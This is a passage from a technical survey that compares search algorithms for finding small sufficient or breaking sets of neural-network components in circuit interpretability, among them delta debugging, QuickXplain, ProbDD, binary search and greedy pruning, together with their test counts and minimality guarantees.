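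In the best case, ddmin takes at most 2 log₂ n tests. This bound, from Zeller and Hildebrandt, holds when only one component is needed and every set that contains it passes. One of the two halves then always passes, so the search becomes an ordinary binary search. For the 2,048 feature maps of ResNet-50, the bounds are 22 tests at best and 4,200,448 at worst.

The number of tests in a real search falls between these extremes and depends mainly on how many components are needed. In one of Zeller and Hildebrandt's experiments, a single letter among a million random characters crashed a graphics program, and ddmin found it in 24 tests. A 755-character C program that crashed a compiler took 733 tests to reduce to 77 characters. The worst-case bound for that program is 572,290 tests.

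The program flex was harder because it crashed only on long runs of characters, and 2,121 characters were needed to trigger the crash. The search cut a million characters to 2,122 in 494 tests, but it took more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more and confirm that no others could be removed. Any search that establishes 1-minimality by testing has to try removing each remaining component at least once, so the final check on a set of k components takes k tests, however the search reached that set.

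Zeller and Hildebrandt also describe dd, an algorithm that needs fewer tests but has a weaker goal. It shrinks a set that passes and enlarges one that fails until the two differ as little as possible. On the line of HTML that crashed the browser, ddmin took 26 tests to reduce the text to its essential tag, while dd took seven to find one character that made the difference between crashing and not crashing. In a model, dd would find a component that matters in one context, much like the breaking point of a quasi-minimal set, but it would not find a small set that preserves the behaviour.

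### Recursive halving with QuickXplain

*QUICKXPLAIN* (Junker, 2004) addresses a similar problem for constraint solvers. When a list of requirements cannot all hold at once, a user wants a small group that already conflicts. Junker's algorithm uses the fact that the test is monotone, meaning that adding requirements never removes a conflict.

QuickXplain splits the components into two halves. It keeps the whole left half and searches the right half for components that are still needed. Then it keeps only those and searches the left half the same way. Each search first tests whether the kept components are enough. If they are, nothing more from that half is needed. If not, the algorithm splits the half again, until it reaches a single component, which it keeps. It skips the test if the kept set has not changed since the test last failed.

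On the eight components above, QuickXplain takes seven tests:

- It keeps 1 to 4, which passes, so 5 to 8 can go.
- It keeps 1 and 2, which fails, so something in 3 and 4 is needed.
- It keeps 1, 2 and 3, which fails, so 4 is needed.
- It keeps 1, 2 and 4, which passes, so 3 can go.
- It keeps 4 alone, which fails, so something in 1 and 2 is needed.
- It keeps 1 and 4, which fails, so 2 is needed.
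- It keeps 2 and 4, which passes, so 1 can go.

QuickXplain takes at most about 2k log₂(n/k) + 2k tests to find a set of k components among n. A half with no needed components takes one test and isn't split again, while a half with at least one leads to two more searches and so at most two more tests. At any level of splitting, at most k blocks can contain a needed component, and adding up the tests across levels gives the bound. If ten of 2,048 feature maps are needed, the bound is about 174 tests. If half of them are needed, it is 4,096, twice as many as testing each map once.

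If the test is monotone, QuickXplain returns a set that is 1-minimal and therefore subset-minimal. Otherwise, the set is still sufficient but may not be 1-minimal. Suppose three components contribute −1, 2 and 1, and the test passes when the total is at least 2. The algorithm tests the first two together, gets a total of 1, and concludes that the third is needed. It later drops the first component, which was the only reason for keeping the third. It returns the second and third, although the second would pass alone. A final round of single removals would show that the third is unnecessary.

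Junker also wanted to let users say which requirements matter most to them. QuickXplain favours components near the start of the list, so a different order can produce a different minimal set. For a model, the list could start with the components that rank highest on a score that takes little compute.

### Probabilistic delta debugging

ProbDD, or probabilistic delta debugging, estimates for each component i the probability pᵢ that it is needed. All components start with the same value, such as 0.2. The search sorts them from least to most likely to be needed, and removes the first s. It chooses s to maximise the expected number of components removed:

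E(s) = s × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₛ)

The product is the probability that none of the s components is needed, in which case the removal should succeed. If it does succeed, all s are gone. If it fails, at least one of them must be needed, and the search raises the estimate for each by dividing it by the probability of that event:

pᵢ ← pᵢ / [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₛ)]

If each component starts with an estimated probability of 0.2 of being needed, removing a block of five has an expected gain of 5 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 1.64 components. If the removal fails, each estimate rises to about 0.30, so the next block with these components will be smaller. If removing a single component fails, its estimate becomes 1 and the search never tries to remove it again.

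These formulas assume that each component is either needed or not, independently of the rest, so they do not allow for backups or cancelling pairs. ProbDD also never retries a component that failed on its own, so it misses components that become removable later. Its results are therefore not guaranteed to be 1-minimal, as Zhang and colleagues point out. They would be with a monotone test, because a component that cannot be removed from a larger set cannot be removed from a smaller one. For other tests, the code in *R/ddmin.R* adds a final sweep that removes any single components that can still be removed.

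Zhang and colleagues compared ProbDD with ddmin on 76 benchmarks to learn why ProbDD is faster. They found that it skips two wasteful kinds of test: trying a small block alone, which rarely works, and retrying a block that has already failed. The probabilities themselves matter little. Each failed removal multiplies them by about 1.58, so they act as counters of failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues' simpler algorithm, CDD, uses actual counters and performed as well as ProbDD. Randomly ordering components with equal probabilities also made no significant difference.

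The finding about small blocks partly supports Khadka and colleagues' decision to test only complements. But Zhang and colleagues took their measurements on programs, where a small fragment often does not compile. Keeping only a few neurons may preserve a behaviour more often than keeping only a few lines of code reproduces a crash.

The starting probability could also matter more for models. A value of 0.2 leads to blocks of four or five, however many components there are. If only ten of 2,048 feature maps were needed, the search would need about 400 tests to try every map once. A starting value of 10/2,048 would give blocks of about 200, but choosing it requires a good guess at how many maps are needed.

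### Weighted blocks

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *WDD*, adapt delta debugging to account for the large differences in size between pieces of a program. For one compiler bug, ddmin divided a program into blocks ranging from five to 8,752 tokens. A large block is more likely to contain something necessary, so trying to remove it usually fails. Their weighted version of ddmin weights each element by its number of tokens and divides the list into blocks of similar total weight. Their weighted version of ProbDD uses the same weights when choosing what to remove.

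A C program of eight parts that crashes a compiler illustrates the difference. All four algorithms reduce it to the same five parts, but standard ddmin takes 30 tests, weighted ddmin 26, ProbDD 15 and weighted ProbDD 11.

The proof of 1-minimality still holds when the block boundaries move, as long as the search ends by trying to remove each component individually. Weighted ddmin can therefore keep the guarantee, but weighted ProbDD, like ProbDD, lacks it.

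It is less clear what a weight would be in a model. Every feature map in the last layer of ResNet-50 has the same dimensions, so weighting by size would change nothing. An estimate of each map's effect on the output might work instead, but the saving would then depend on the estimate's accuracy.

### Skipping tests that should fail

If a kept set fails a monotone test, all its subsets must fail too, so there is no need to test them. In the trace on eight components, the set {3, 4} fails, so {4} must fail. The set {1, 2} also fails, so {2} must fail. Skipping these two reduces the number of different tests from nine to seven.

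Few real tests are completely monotone. Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, estimate how monotone a test is during the search. After each test, their method updates the number of results that fit monotonicity minus the number that violate it, and converts this difference into a confidence between 0 and 1. Before testing a subset of a set that failed, it skips the test with a probability equal to that confidence.

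A skipped test might have passed, so the result is guaranteed to be 1-minimal only if the test is monotone. As with ProbDD, a final sweep that tests the removal of each remaining element on its own would restore the guarantee.

Tao and Xue added their method to Chisel, a program reducer that uses reinforcement learning to choose promising tests, and compared it with the original Chisel and with ProbDD. The table shows their results and those of Zhou and colleagues, who tested 62 programs and data files. The tools HDD and Perses apply delta debugging to a program's syntax tree, so they remove whole statements or expressions.

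| Method | Compared with | Time saved | Result smaller by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ddmin, in HDD | ddmin | 51.31% | 9.12% |
| Weighted ddmin, in Perses | ddmin | 7.47% | 0.96% |
| Weighted ProbDD, in HDD | ProbDD | 11.98% | 13.40% |
| Weighted ProbDD, in Perses | ProbDD | 9.72% | 2.20% |
| Monotonicity assessment | Chisel | 59.2% | 6.7% |
| Monotonicity assessment | ProbDD | 22.0% | 3.0% |

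The same change to ddmin cut the time HDD took by half and the time Perses took by less than a tenth. Perses already uses the grammar to choose what to remove, which probably leaves less for the weights to improve.

### Searching for subgraphs

A circuit is a subgraph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them. *Solving Subgraph Extraction Problems Using ∆Search* (Valan Arasu and Gupta, 2026) adapts delta debugging to a broad class of graph problems. Its algorithm, Delta Search, looks for a subgraph that maximises a reward minus a penalty. It assumes that adding a node or an edge never lowers the reward or the penalty.

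The search for a small sufficient set fits this form if the preservation test is monotone. The reward is 0 for a set that passes and minus infinity for one that fails, and the penalty is the number of components. If the test is not monotone, adding components can lower the reward, and the assumption does not hold.

Delta Search calls the scoring function at most on the order of n² times. Valan Arasu and Gupta state that it always finds maximal or minimal solutions, which for a monotone preservation test means a subset-minimal set. They tried it on six graph problems, including finding the largest part of a network that can be drawn without crossing lines. It matched or beat existing fast methods on three of the problems, and on the other three its solutions were about 89 per cent as good as the best known.

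They also combined Delta Search with an exact algorithm, which guarantees the best answer but can take exponential time. Delta Search quickly found solutions that let the exact algorithm discard options that could not do better. This made the exact algorithm 2.639 times as fast on the problem of crossing lines. A search for the smallest sufficient set could use a quickly found 1-minimal set in the same way, to rule out every set at least as large.

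### Why the savings may not carry over to models

None of these percentages comes from a neural network, and the figures for one would probably differ. Many tests on programs fail only because the remaining text is not valid code. In an example from Kumbhakern and Gopinath, byte-level delta debugging runs 111 tests on 49 bytes of C, and 103 of them are on code that does not compile. Cutting at the boundaries between words and symbols instead reduces the number of tests to 58. A network has no grammar, so a method that saves time by avoiding invalid code would not save time there.

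Neighbouring lines in a program often belong together, so a whole block of them may be irrelevant. Neighbouring patches of an image are similar. But the numbering of feature maps or neurons within a layer is usually arbitrary, so a block of 100 consecutive neurons is more or less a random sample. If ten of 2,048 neurons are needed, scattered at random, a block of 100 has about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one. Sorting the neurons by estimated importance would group most of the unneeded ones together and make large removals more likely to succeed.

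The search that runs the fewest tests may also not be the fastest. A shorter program usually compiles faster, but a network with half of its neurons set to zero normally does as much arithmetic as the full network. A graphics processor can test many kept sets in one batch. All the complements in a round of ddmin can share a batch, whereas QuickXplain often needs the result of one test before it can choose the next.

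Even within engineering, removing parts in blocks does not always work best. Lee, Riener and De Micheli (2022), in *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications*, built a tool that shrinks digital circuits that trigger bugs in design software. It replaces the binary search with removal rules suited to circuits, such as deleting a gate along with everything that feeds only that gate. Its results were as small as or smaller than those of an existing delta debugger for circuits, and it needed half as many tests.

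## Binary search along a ranked list of components

Binary search takes far fewer tests than delta debugging but guarantees only a quasi-minimal set, which may still contain many unnecessary components. We put the components in a fixed order, from least to most important, and look for a point where removing one more makes the test fail. With 16,384 components, this takes 14 tests.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

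Adolfi and colleagues proposed this search, and Hadad and colleagues wrote pseudocode for it. The components are c₁ to cₙ in the chosen order, and P(k) is the result of the preservation test after removing the first k of them. P(0) is the result for the full model, and P(n) is the result for the empty set.

```
low ← 0, high ← n        (requires P(0) = pass and P(n) = fail)
while high − low > 1:
    mid ← (low + high) / 2, rounded down
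    if P(mid) = pass:  low ← mid
    otherwise:         high ← mid
return the components from position low + 1 to n
```

Throughout the search, `P(low)` passes and `P(high)` fails. This is true at the start by assumption and stays true because `low` only moves to points that pass and `high` only to points that fail. The loop ends when `high = low + 1`. The returned set is what remains after removing the first `low` components, so it passes. Removing its first member as well gives the set tested at `high`, which fails. That member is therefore a breaking component, and the returned set is quasi-minimal.

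Each test halves the distance between low and high, so searching n components takes at most log₂ n tests, rounded up. The limit is 11 tests for the 2,048 feature maps of ResNet-50 and 17 for the 86,016 neurons in the "an" experiment.

The pseudocode doesn't test the two ends of the list, so a user should check the full and empty sets first, as before any search. If the empty set passes, the search can run to the end, return cₙ alone and wrongly label it a breaking component. In a related experiment on digit images, Hadad and colleagues found one case in which even an empty circuit met their test, and they excluded it.

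### What the search can miss

If the test is monotone, P changes from pass to fail only once along the list. Binary search finds that change, and no other cut-off in the same ranking gives a smaller sufficient set. If the test is not monotone, there may be several changes, and the search finds only one.

| Number removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
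| Number kept | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Result | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail |

The search first removes four components, which fails. It then removes two, which passes, and three, which fails. It returns components 3 to 8 and identifies component 3 as the one whose removal causes the failure. Components 7 and 8 would have been enough, but after the first failure the search never removes more than four.

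Two components that cancel can produce this pattern. Suppose the model adds up its components' contributions and the test requires a total of exactly 2. Component 3 contributes 1, component 5 contributes −1, components 7 and 8 contribute 1 each, and the others contribute nothing. Removing component 3 lowers the total to 1, and also removing component 5 brings it back to 2.

The order alone can determine whether the search finds a smallest set or removes nothing. Hadad and colleagues show this with the ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x network described earlier, counting its output node as a fourth component. If the order is the first ReLU, x, the second ReLU, and the output node, the search tries removing the first two components and then only the first. Both tests fail, so it returns the whole network. But if the two ReLU units come first, the search removes both in its first test and ends with two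 components, the fewest possible.

Even with a monotone test, the search keeps the component whose removal breaks the behaviour and every component ranked above it, needed or not. If only component 3 of eight matters, the search still returns components 3 to 8. If a behaviour needs k components, the number kept equals the position, counted from the top of the ranking, of the lowest-ranked of the k. This number is k if the ranking is perfect and averages k(n + 1)/(k + 1) if n components are ranked at random, so a search for ten needed maps among 2,048 would keep about 1,863. In Hadad and colleagues' comparison, binary search was fastest but left larger circuits than greedy pruning.

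### Bisection against a full scan in transformers

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested how often binary search (also called bisection) goes wrong by comparing it with an exhaustive scan on four transformers. The comparison concerns breaking sets rather than sufficient ones, so the ranking is reversed, with the most important components first.

For each prediction, Oskin ranks individual feed-forward units and attention channels (single numbers in an attention head's output) by how much they add to the logit of the predicted token. The list stops when its members account for 90 per cent of the net total. The goal is to find the smallest k for which removing the top k components changes the predicted token. Binary search finds this k reliably only if removing more components never brings the original prediction back.

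Oskin trained two of the models, both with the GPT-2 Small architecture, one using the usual GELU activation function and the other a sigmoid. The remaining two are the released GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and Llama-3.2 1B. The scan tried every prefix length.

| Model | Predictions | Changed by some prefix | Effect monotone | Bisection exact | Worst overshoot (components) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
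| GELU model | 39 | 25 | 72% | 84% | 4 |
| Sigmoid model | 38 | 37 | 89% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-2 | 33 | 31 | 84% | 94% | 16 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 32 | 29 | 83% | 90% | 25 |

The percentages are out of the 122 predictions that some prefix changed. On 21 of these, a longer prefix restored the original prediction after a shorter one had changed it. Bisection missed the shortest prefix that changed the prediction on nine of those 21, and found it on the other twelve only because of where its midpoints happened to fall. No prefix changed the token on the remaining 20 of the 142 predictions, so bisection had no failing endpoint to start from.

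Every error was an overshoot, because bisection always returns a prefix that changes the prediction, and its result therefore can't be shorter than the shortest such prefix. Oskin warns that a table of median sizes found by bisection can look correct even when some of the individual results are wrong.

Oskin's explanation is that components lower in the ranking draw on many of the same sources as those above them, and sometimes on the higher-ranked components themselves. Removing the top k therefore changes what the rest compute, so removing one more component acts on an altered network. The remaining components can also make up for some of the loss. In the GELU model, removing the top 4, 16 or 64 components lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42 to 50 per cent of the sum of their contributions.

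Oskin therefore scans upwards from a single component and stops at the first prefix that changes the prediction. This finds the shortest such prefix whether or not the effect is monotone. The smallest breaking set may not be a prefix, so Oskin describes the result as a bound. The scan was practical because the lists were short. In the GELU model, the median list has 53 components and the median shortest prefix has 13, so a typical scan takes about 13 tests where bisection would take six. For a list of 16,384 components, a scan could take thousands more tests than bisection.

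Bisection may do worse when the goal is a sufficient set. Removing a few components leaves most of the model working normally, but keeping only a few puts it in a state far from any it usually reaches. Oskin also kept progressively larger sets of components in Llama-3.2 1B and ablated the rest. 12 per cent of predictions survived with 154 components, none with 588 and 38 per cent with 1,724. For the predictions that survived with 154, a binary search that tried 588 first would have failed, moved on to larger sets and never tried the smaller one.

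### Where the ranking comes from

Ranking components by the size of their activations takes the least compute, because it needs only a single forward pass. But a component can be very active without affecting the behaviour being studied. Oskin compared this ranking with two others in the GELU model by removing each ranking's top components and dividing the drop in the predicted token's logit by the average change in all other logits. A higher ratio means the ranking picked out components more specific to that prediction.

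| Ranked by | Top 4 removed | Top 16 removed | Top 64 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the logit, with its sign | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Absolute size of the contribution | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Activation size | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Ignoring the sign hurts because a component that pushes strongly against the predicted token then ranks near the top. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein language models detect repeated sequences, nevertheless ranks neurons by absolute importance. It uses binary search to find what share of neurons the circuit must keep to retain about 80 per cent of the model's performance on the task. Whether the sign should count depends on the test. Passing a KL test, for example, may require keeping components that suppress the top answer.

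Gradients offer a more direct estimate. If m is the measured output, a is a component's activation and a′ is its replacement, the predicted effect of ablation is (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components, so the ranking takes about as much compute as a few tests. But the formula assumes that m changes at a constant rate between a and a′.

This assumption fails for backups. When either of two components is enough, a small change to one has no effect on the output, so both can receive a score of zero. Chen and colleagues report that edge attribution patching, a gradient method for ranking connections, misses all of these OR connections. It produced much better circuits when they combined scores from ablating connections in the intact model with scores from restoring them in an ablated model. Adding the restoration scores made little difference for two methods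 that do not use the linear estimate.

Even when the test is monotone, a binary search can keep far more components than necessary if the ranking misses that either of two components is enough. Suppose a model has eight components and a behaviour needs only one of two of them, while removing any of the other six shifts the output slightly. Removing either of the two alone changes nothing, so both score zero and go to the front of the list, where components are removed first. The model passes the test with the first removed but fails with both removed, so the search keeps seven components when one would be enough.

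Ablating each component separately replaces the estimate with a measurement, but it misses backups for the same reason. It also takes one test per component, so ranking 16,384 components takes 16,384 tests, and the binary search adds only 14. A pass of greedy pruning would take as many tests as the ranking and would also check each removal against the current set. Single ablations make more sense when one ranking will serve many searches, for instance at several thresholds.

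Even an accurate ranking of individual components may scatter the members of a good set throughout the list. Using a search that re-ranks components as it goes, Oskin found that a median of eight components, out of 46,080, could reproduce a prediction in the GELU model with everything else at that position set to zero. The eight components with the largest contributions reproduced the prediction in only 7 per cent of 115 cases. The best set had to include components that supply the others with input, which a ranking by direct contribution can place far down the list.

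### Cheap safeguards

Testing a coarse grid of cut-offs before bisecting can avoid missing a smaller set. We then bisect between the passing grid point that removes the most components and the next grid point, which must fail. In the eight-component example, the model passes with two components removed, fails with four removed and passes with six removed. A fourth test fails with seven removed, so the search keeps two components. For 16,384 components, a grid that divides the list into 16 equal parts takes 15 tests, and the search within one part takes ten more. The grid tests can run in one batch.

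A grid can still miss a short range of sizes that pass. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses a grid to compare a standard language model with an adversarially trained version on the task of working out which of two people named in a sentence receives something. To recover 95 per cent of the full model's performance, the standard model needed 16,000 connections and the adversarially trained one needed 2,000. The paper notes that performance actually reaches the threshold between the reported grid point and the one before it. If performance sometimes falls as connections are added, it could also have reached the threshold earlier, between two smaller grid points.

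A finer scan is safer but takes more tests. *The Validation Gap* (2025), which studies how language models handle arithmetic errors, starts with the 100 connections that have the largest gradient scores and adds 20 at a time. It stops when the circuit recovers between 99 and 101 per cent of the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. Reaching 1,000 connections takes 46 tests. The upper limit is a reason to scan, because adding connections can make a passing circuit fail by pushing it above 101 per cent, and adding more can bring it back down.

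If a full scan takes too many tests, scanning only the prefix lengths near bisection's answer may be enough. In Oskin's data, checking the 25 lengths just below that answer would have corrected all nine errors, though a different model could need a wider scan.

Another option is to search under several rankings and keep the smallest result. *LAWFUL* (2026) does something similar with greedy pruning. It prunes each circuit in eight random orders, continuing in each until none of the components eligible for removal can be removed on its own, and keeps the smallest circuit. Random orders would suit binary search poorly, since a single necessary component ranked near the bottom makes the search keep almost everything. Rankings from different scoring methods are a better choice. Eight searches over 16,384 components take only 112 tests.

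Binary search doesn't remove unneeded components ranked above the boundary, so a second stage has to try removing each remaining component. If binary search cuts 16,384 components to 200, one pass over those takes 200 more tests, or 214 in total. One pass gives a subset-minimal set if the test is monotone; otherwise, repeated passes give a 1-minimal one.

When only a few components matter, we can use fewer tests by marking the breaking component as needed, moving it to the end of the list and searching the rest again. We stop as soon as the marked components pass on their own. If the test is monotone, this also gives a subset-minimal set, and finding ten needed maps among 2,048 takes at most about 120 tests. In the example where only component 3 matters, we need just one more test after the first search.

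Oskin's search for sufficient sets replaces the fixed ranking with one updated after each cut. It scores each remaining component by how far the predicted token stays ahead of its nearest rival when that component is removed. Starting with the least harmful removals, it drops the largest group that the set can lose, then scores the rest again. It stops when no single removal passes. Because one forward pass can score many candidates, the whole search takes a few dozen passes on the twelve-layer models. On a 24-layer model, most searches still finished, but a minority reached a limit ten times as large and returned only an upper bound.

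## Greedy pruning and what each search costs

Greedy pruning takes one test per component, which is far more than binary search and often more than delta debugging. But the number of tests in a pass does not depend on which components matter or where they sit in the order, and if the test is monotone, a single pass ends in a subset-minimal set. Whether greedy pruning is a good choice depends mainly on how many components the behaviour needs.

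### One pass or several

The search starts from the full model and goes through the components in a fixed order. It removes each one, runs the preservation test, and puts the component back if the test fails. Hadad and colleagues work from the last layer to the first.

If the test is not monotone, n tests guarantee only that the final set is sufficient, not that it is minimal. A greedy pass can also go wrong on the QuickXplain example, in which contributions of −1, 2 and 1 must total at least 2. If the pass tries removing the 1 first, it has to keep it to offset the −1. It then removes the −1, which makes the 1 unnecessary, but it never tries removing the 1 again.

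A greedy pass may not even return a quasi-minimal set. Hadad and colleagues prove that the pass reaches a quasi-minimal set when a removal first fails, but later removals can undo this. Suppose A, B and C pass together, A and B pass together or alone, and C with only one of the others fails. The pass cannot remove A or B while C is present. It then removes C and stops, leaving A and B even though either could now be removed.

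Repeating the pass until it removes nothing solves both problems. The final set is then 1-minimal, because the last pass tried removing each component and every removal failed the test. In the worst case each pass removes one component, so the search takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 tests. That is six for the three contributions above and 524,800 for 1,024 components. The direction of the pass can determine whether the worst case occurs. If the test passes only when the kept set is components 1 to m for some m, a pass that starts at component 1 removes only the last component, while a pass that starts at the other end removes everything except component 1.

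A 1-minimal set can still be large. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that fits a formula to data points, and looked for the attention heads and feed-forward blocks it uses to produce an operator such as sin. They ran greedy passes in alternating directions until nothing changed. The resulting circuits were larger overall than those from their own method, PATCHES, and two of them failed on new equations. They attribute this to early removals, which can commit the search to a poor set.

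PATCHES uses an evolutionary algorithm instead. It samples many kept sets at once, scores each by its size plus 100 times any shortfall in performance, and shifts later samples towards the sets with the lowest scores. This process doesn't guarantee a minimal set, so van Breda and Acar finish with greedy passes, which rarely remove anything more.

### ACDC and the limit on each loss

ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a single greedy pass over the connections of a language model. It starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node it tries resample ablation on the incoming connections, one at a time. If D(H) is the average KL divergence between the full model and the current circuit H, ACDC removes connection e when

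D(H ∖ {e}) − D(H) < τ.

This rule limits the loss from each removal but not the total. After m removals, it guarantees only that D(H) is below mτ. When Conmy and colleagues kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small, ACDC made roughly 31,900 removals. At τ = 0.01, the guarantee would be a divergence below 319. That bound is too loose to be useful, because even a model that gave all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. To guarantee a total below 0.2, τ would have to be about 0.000006.

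In practice, most removals leave the divergence almost unchanged and some lower it, so the total is usually far below the bound. But the rule depends on the order of earlier removals, so it doesn't define a fixed set of passing circuits, and the proofs about minimal sets don't apply to it. Conmy and colleagues report one case where the order of a node's incoming connections changed the result.

A limit on the total loss also has a weakness, because early removals can use up the allowance. Suppose losses are additive and the total may not exceed 0.2. Removing the first component adds 0.15, and removing each of the next 20 adds 0.01. A pass with only the total limit removes the first component and five others, and keeps 15. A pass that also refuses any single loss above 0.01 keeps the first component and removes the other 20, for the same total. Using both limits protects important components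 and still limits the total loss.

### Removing the least important component first

Backward selection avoids a fixed order by trying every remaining component at each step. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, use it to find what they call sufficient input subsets: small groups of input features, such as words, that keep a model's confidence in a decision at or above a threshold. Their method has two stages:

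1. Mask each remaining feature in turn and measure the confidence. Permanently mask the feature whose loss leaves the confidence highest, and repeat until no features remain.
2. Start from the fully masked input and restore features in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked. Stop when the confidence reaches the threshold.

The result is 1-minimal even if the test is not monotone. Let S be the set at which the second stage stops. Before the second stage added the last feature, the set's confidence was below the threshold. The first stage had removed that same feature from S because doing so left the highest confidence of any single removal. Removing any other single feature from S must therefore leave the confidence below the threshold.

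Carter and colleagues continue masking after the confidence first falls below the threshold because the confidence can recover later. The second stage starts with every feature masked, so it finds the smallest set along the search path that meets the threshold. A binary search over the same path could miss that set.

One complete run always takes n(n + 1)/2 tests, as many as repeated greedy passes take in the worst case. Carter and colleagues then mask the set they have found and search the remaining features for another. They repeat this until the remaining features no longer support the decision. This gives several separate sets for one decision, each found with about the same number of tests.

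A single run on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would take about 1.26 billion tests. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) makes the method practical for such images by ordering the pixels with one gradient calculation per round and masking several at a time. The resulting set is still sufficient but may be larger than the one the full method would find.

### Growing a set from nothing

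Greedy search can also run forwards, adding the component that helps most at each step. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, use forward search to find attention heads that copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. They want a breaking set, so they add each chosen head to the group they ablate.

The search first ablates every head on its own and keeps the 30 whose removal most lowers the log-probability of the right answer. Each step then ablates one more of these 30, choosing the head that lowers it most given the heads already ablated. The search stops at ten heads, or earlier if a step adds less than 5 per cent of the first head's effect. Ten steps take 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 tests. Each test runs 120 prompts, for a total of 30,600 forward passes, not counting the first screening of 128 to 1,152 heads.

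Growing the group jointly can reveal a backup head, because its effect appears once the main head is ablated. Kadir and colleagues compared the groups with sets of 20 heads chosen mainly by testing heads one at a time. Only three to five heads appeared in both, although ablating either selection did similar damage. But forward growth can miss a pair in which either head alone can sustain the behaviour. Ablating just one has no effect, so neither may reach the pool of 30, and the search has no basis for adding either one first.

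The same problem arises in reverse when the goal is a sufficient set. If two components work only together, adding either one to an empty set has no effect. Carter and colleagues prefer backward selection because it starts with both present, so removing either one causes a loss. Forward growth also doesn't guarantee a minimal set, since a component chosen early may become unnecessary after later additions.

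### Counting tests on 1,024 units

A simple example shows when removing blocks saves tests. A model has 1,024 units, and the test passes exactly when the kept set includes every needed unit, so the test is monotone. The table uses Khadka and colleagues' version of ddmin, which tests only complements and returns to two blocks after each success. If the blocks cannot be equal in size, the larger ones come first. The search does not store results, so repeated tests count again.

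| Units needed | One greedy pass | ddmin, complements only | QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1,024 | 20 | 11 |
| 1 and 1,024 | 1,024 | 86 | 29 |
| 1 to 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| Every odd-numbered unit | 1,024 | over 260,000 | 1,534 |
| All | 1,024 | 2,046 | 2,046 |

When only units 1 and 2 matter, ddmin tries to remove the first half, fails, and then removes the second half. Nine such halvings take 18 tests and leave two units. Two more tests show that neither can be removed.

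If the two needed units are at opposite ends, the search can remove neither half. With four blocks, it must keep the first but can remove the second. Each successful removal therefore takes four tests and eliminates only about a quarter of the remaining units. Reducing 1,024 units to two takes 21 successful removals, or 84 tests, and the final check takes two more.

When every unit matters, ddmin tries 2 blocks, then 4, then 8, and so on up to 1,024 single units. All 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 tests fail. The greedy pass runs only the last 1,024 of them.

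The two rows with 512 needed units show how much the number of tests depends on the arrangement of those units. If the needed units are together at the start, two tests remove all the rest, and confirming the needed units brings the total to 1,024. If they alternate with unneeded units, the search can remove only one unit at a time, as described earlier, and it starts again with large blocks after each success, so at least 510 tests fail before each of the 512 removals. Keeping the block size after a success, as standard ddmin does, avoids most of this repetition but still takes more than 100,000 tests.

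### The fewest tests any search could take

Some of these tests are unavoidable. Suppose exactly k of n units are needed, but we do not know which. There are C(n, k) ("n choose k") possible answers. Each test has two outcomes, so t tests can produce at most 2ᵗ different sequences of results. If two answers led to the same sequence, the search could not distinguish them. Any search that works for every possible answer therefore needs at least log₂ C(n, k) tests in the worst case.

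Two needed units among 1,024 could be any of 523,776 pairs, so the bound is 19 tests. QuickXplain takes only 11 tests when the pair is 1 and 2, but as a result it needs more for other pairs, such as 29 for 1 and 1,024. For ten needed feature maps among the 2,048 in ResNet-50, the bound is 89 tests. The repeated binary search described earlier takes at most about 120, so a better search could save little in that case.

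If 512 of the 1,024 units are needed, the lower bound rises to 1,019 tests, so no search can beat a greedy pass by more than five tests on every arrangement. If all 1,024 are needed, no search can use fewer tests than the greedy pass, because it takes a separate failed test to show that each unit matters.

Removing blocks therefore saves tests when few components are needed and they sit close together in the order. The number of needed components depends on the model and the test, but we can choose the order. Placing units 1 and 1,024 next to each other at one end of the list would cut ddmin's tests from 86 to 20. When a large share of the components is needed, a better order hardly helps. The circuits that van Breda and Acar found contained 40 to 78 per cent of the components they searched. If 40 per cent of 1,024 units are needed, the lower bound is about 990 tests.

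### Costs and guarantees compared

In this table, n is the number of components and k is the size of the set the search returns. The guarantees assume that the full set passes and the empty set fails.

| Method | Tests | Guarantee with any test | Guarantee with a monotone test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | log₂ n, rounded up | Quasi-minimal | Quasi-minimal |
| One greedy pass | n | Sufficient only | Subset-minimal |
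| Repeated greedy passes | At most n(n + 1)/2 | 1-minimal | Subset-minimal |
| ddmin | 2 log₂ n at best, n² + 3n at worst | 1-minimal | Subset-minimal |
| QuickXplain | At most about 2k log₂(n/k) + 2k | Sufficient only | Subset-minimal |
| Backward selection | n(n + 1)/2 | 1-minimal | Subset-minimal |
| ACDC | n | None on the total loss | None on the total loss |

The number of tests determines the waiting time only if they run one after another. A greedy pass must run them this way, because each test depends on whether the previous component was removed. In backward selection, the tests within a round are independent. Carter and colleagues note that running each round as one batch requires only n batches, here 1,024 instead of 524,800 separate tests.

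Delta debugging benefits even more from running tests in parallel. If all 1,024 units are needed, its 2,046 tests form only ten rounds, one for each block size. If only units 1 and 1,024 are needed, it takes 43 rounds. With a large enough graphics processor, ddmin could therefore finish long before a greedy pass that runs half as many tests.

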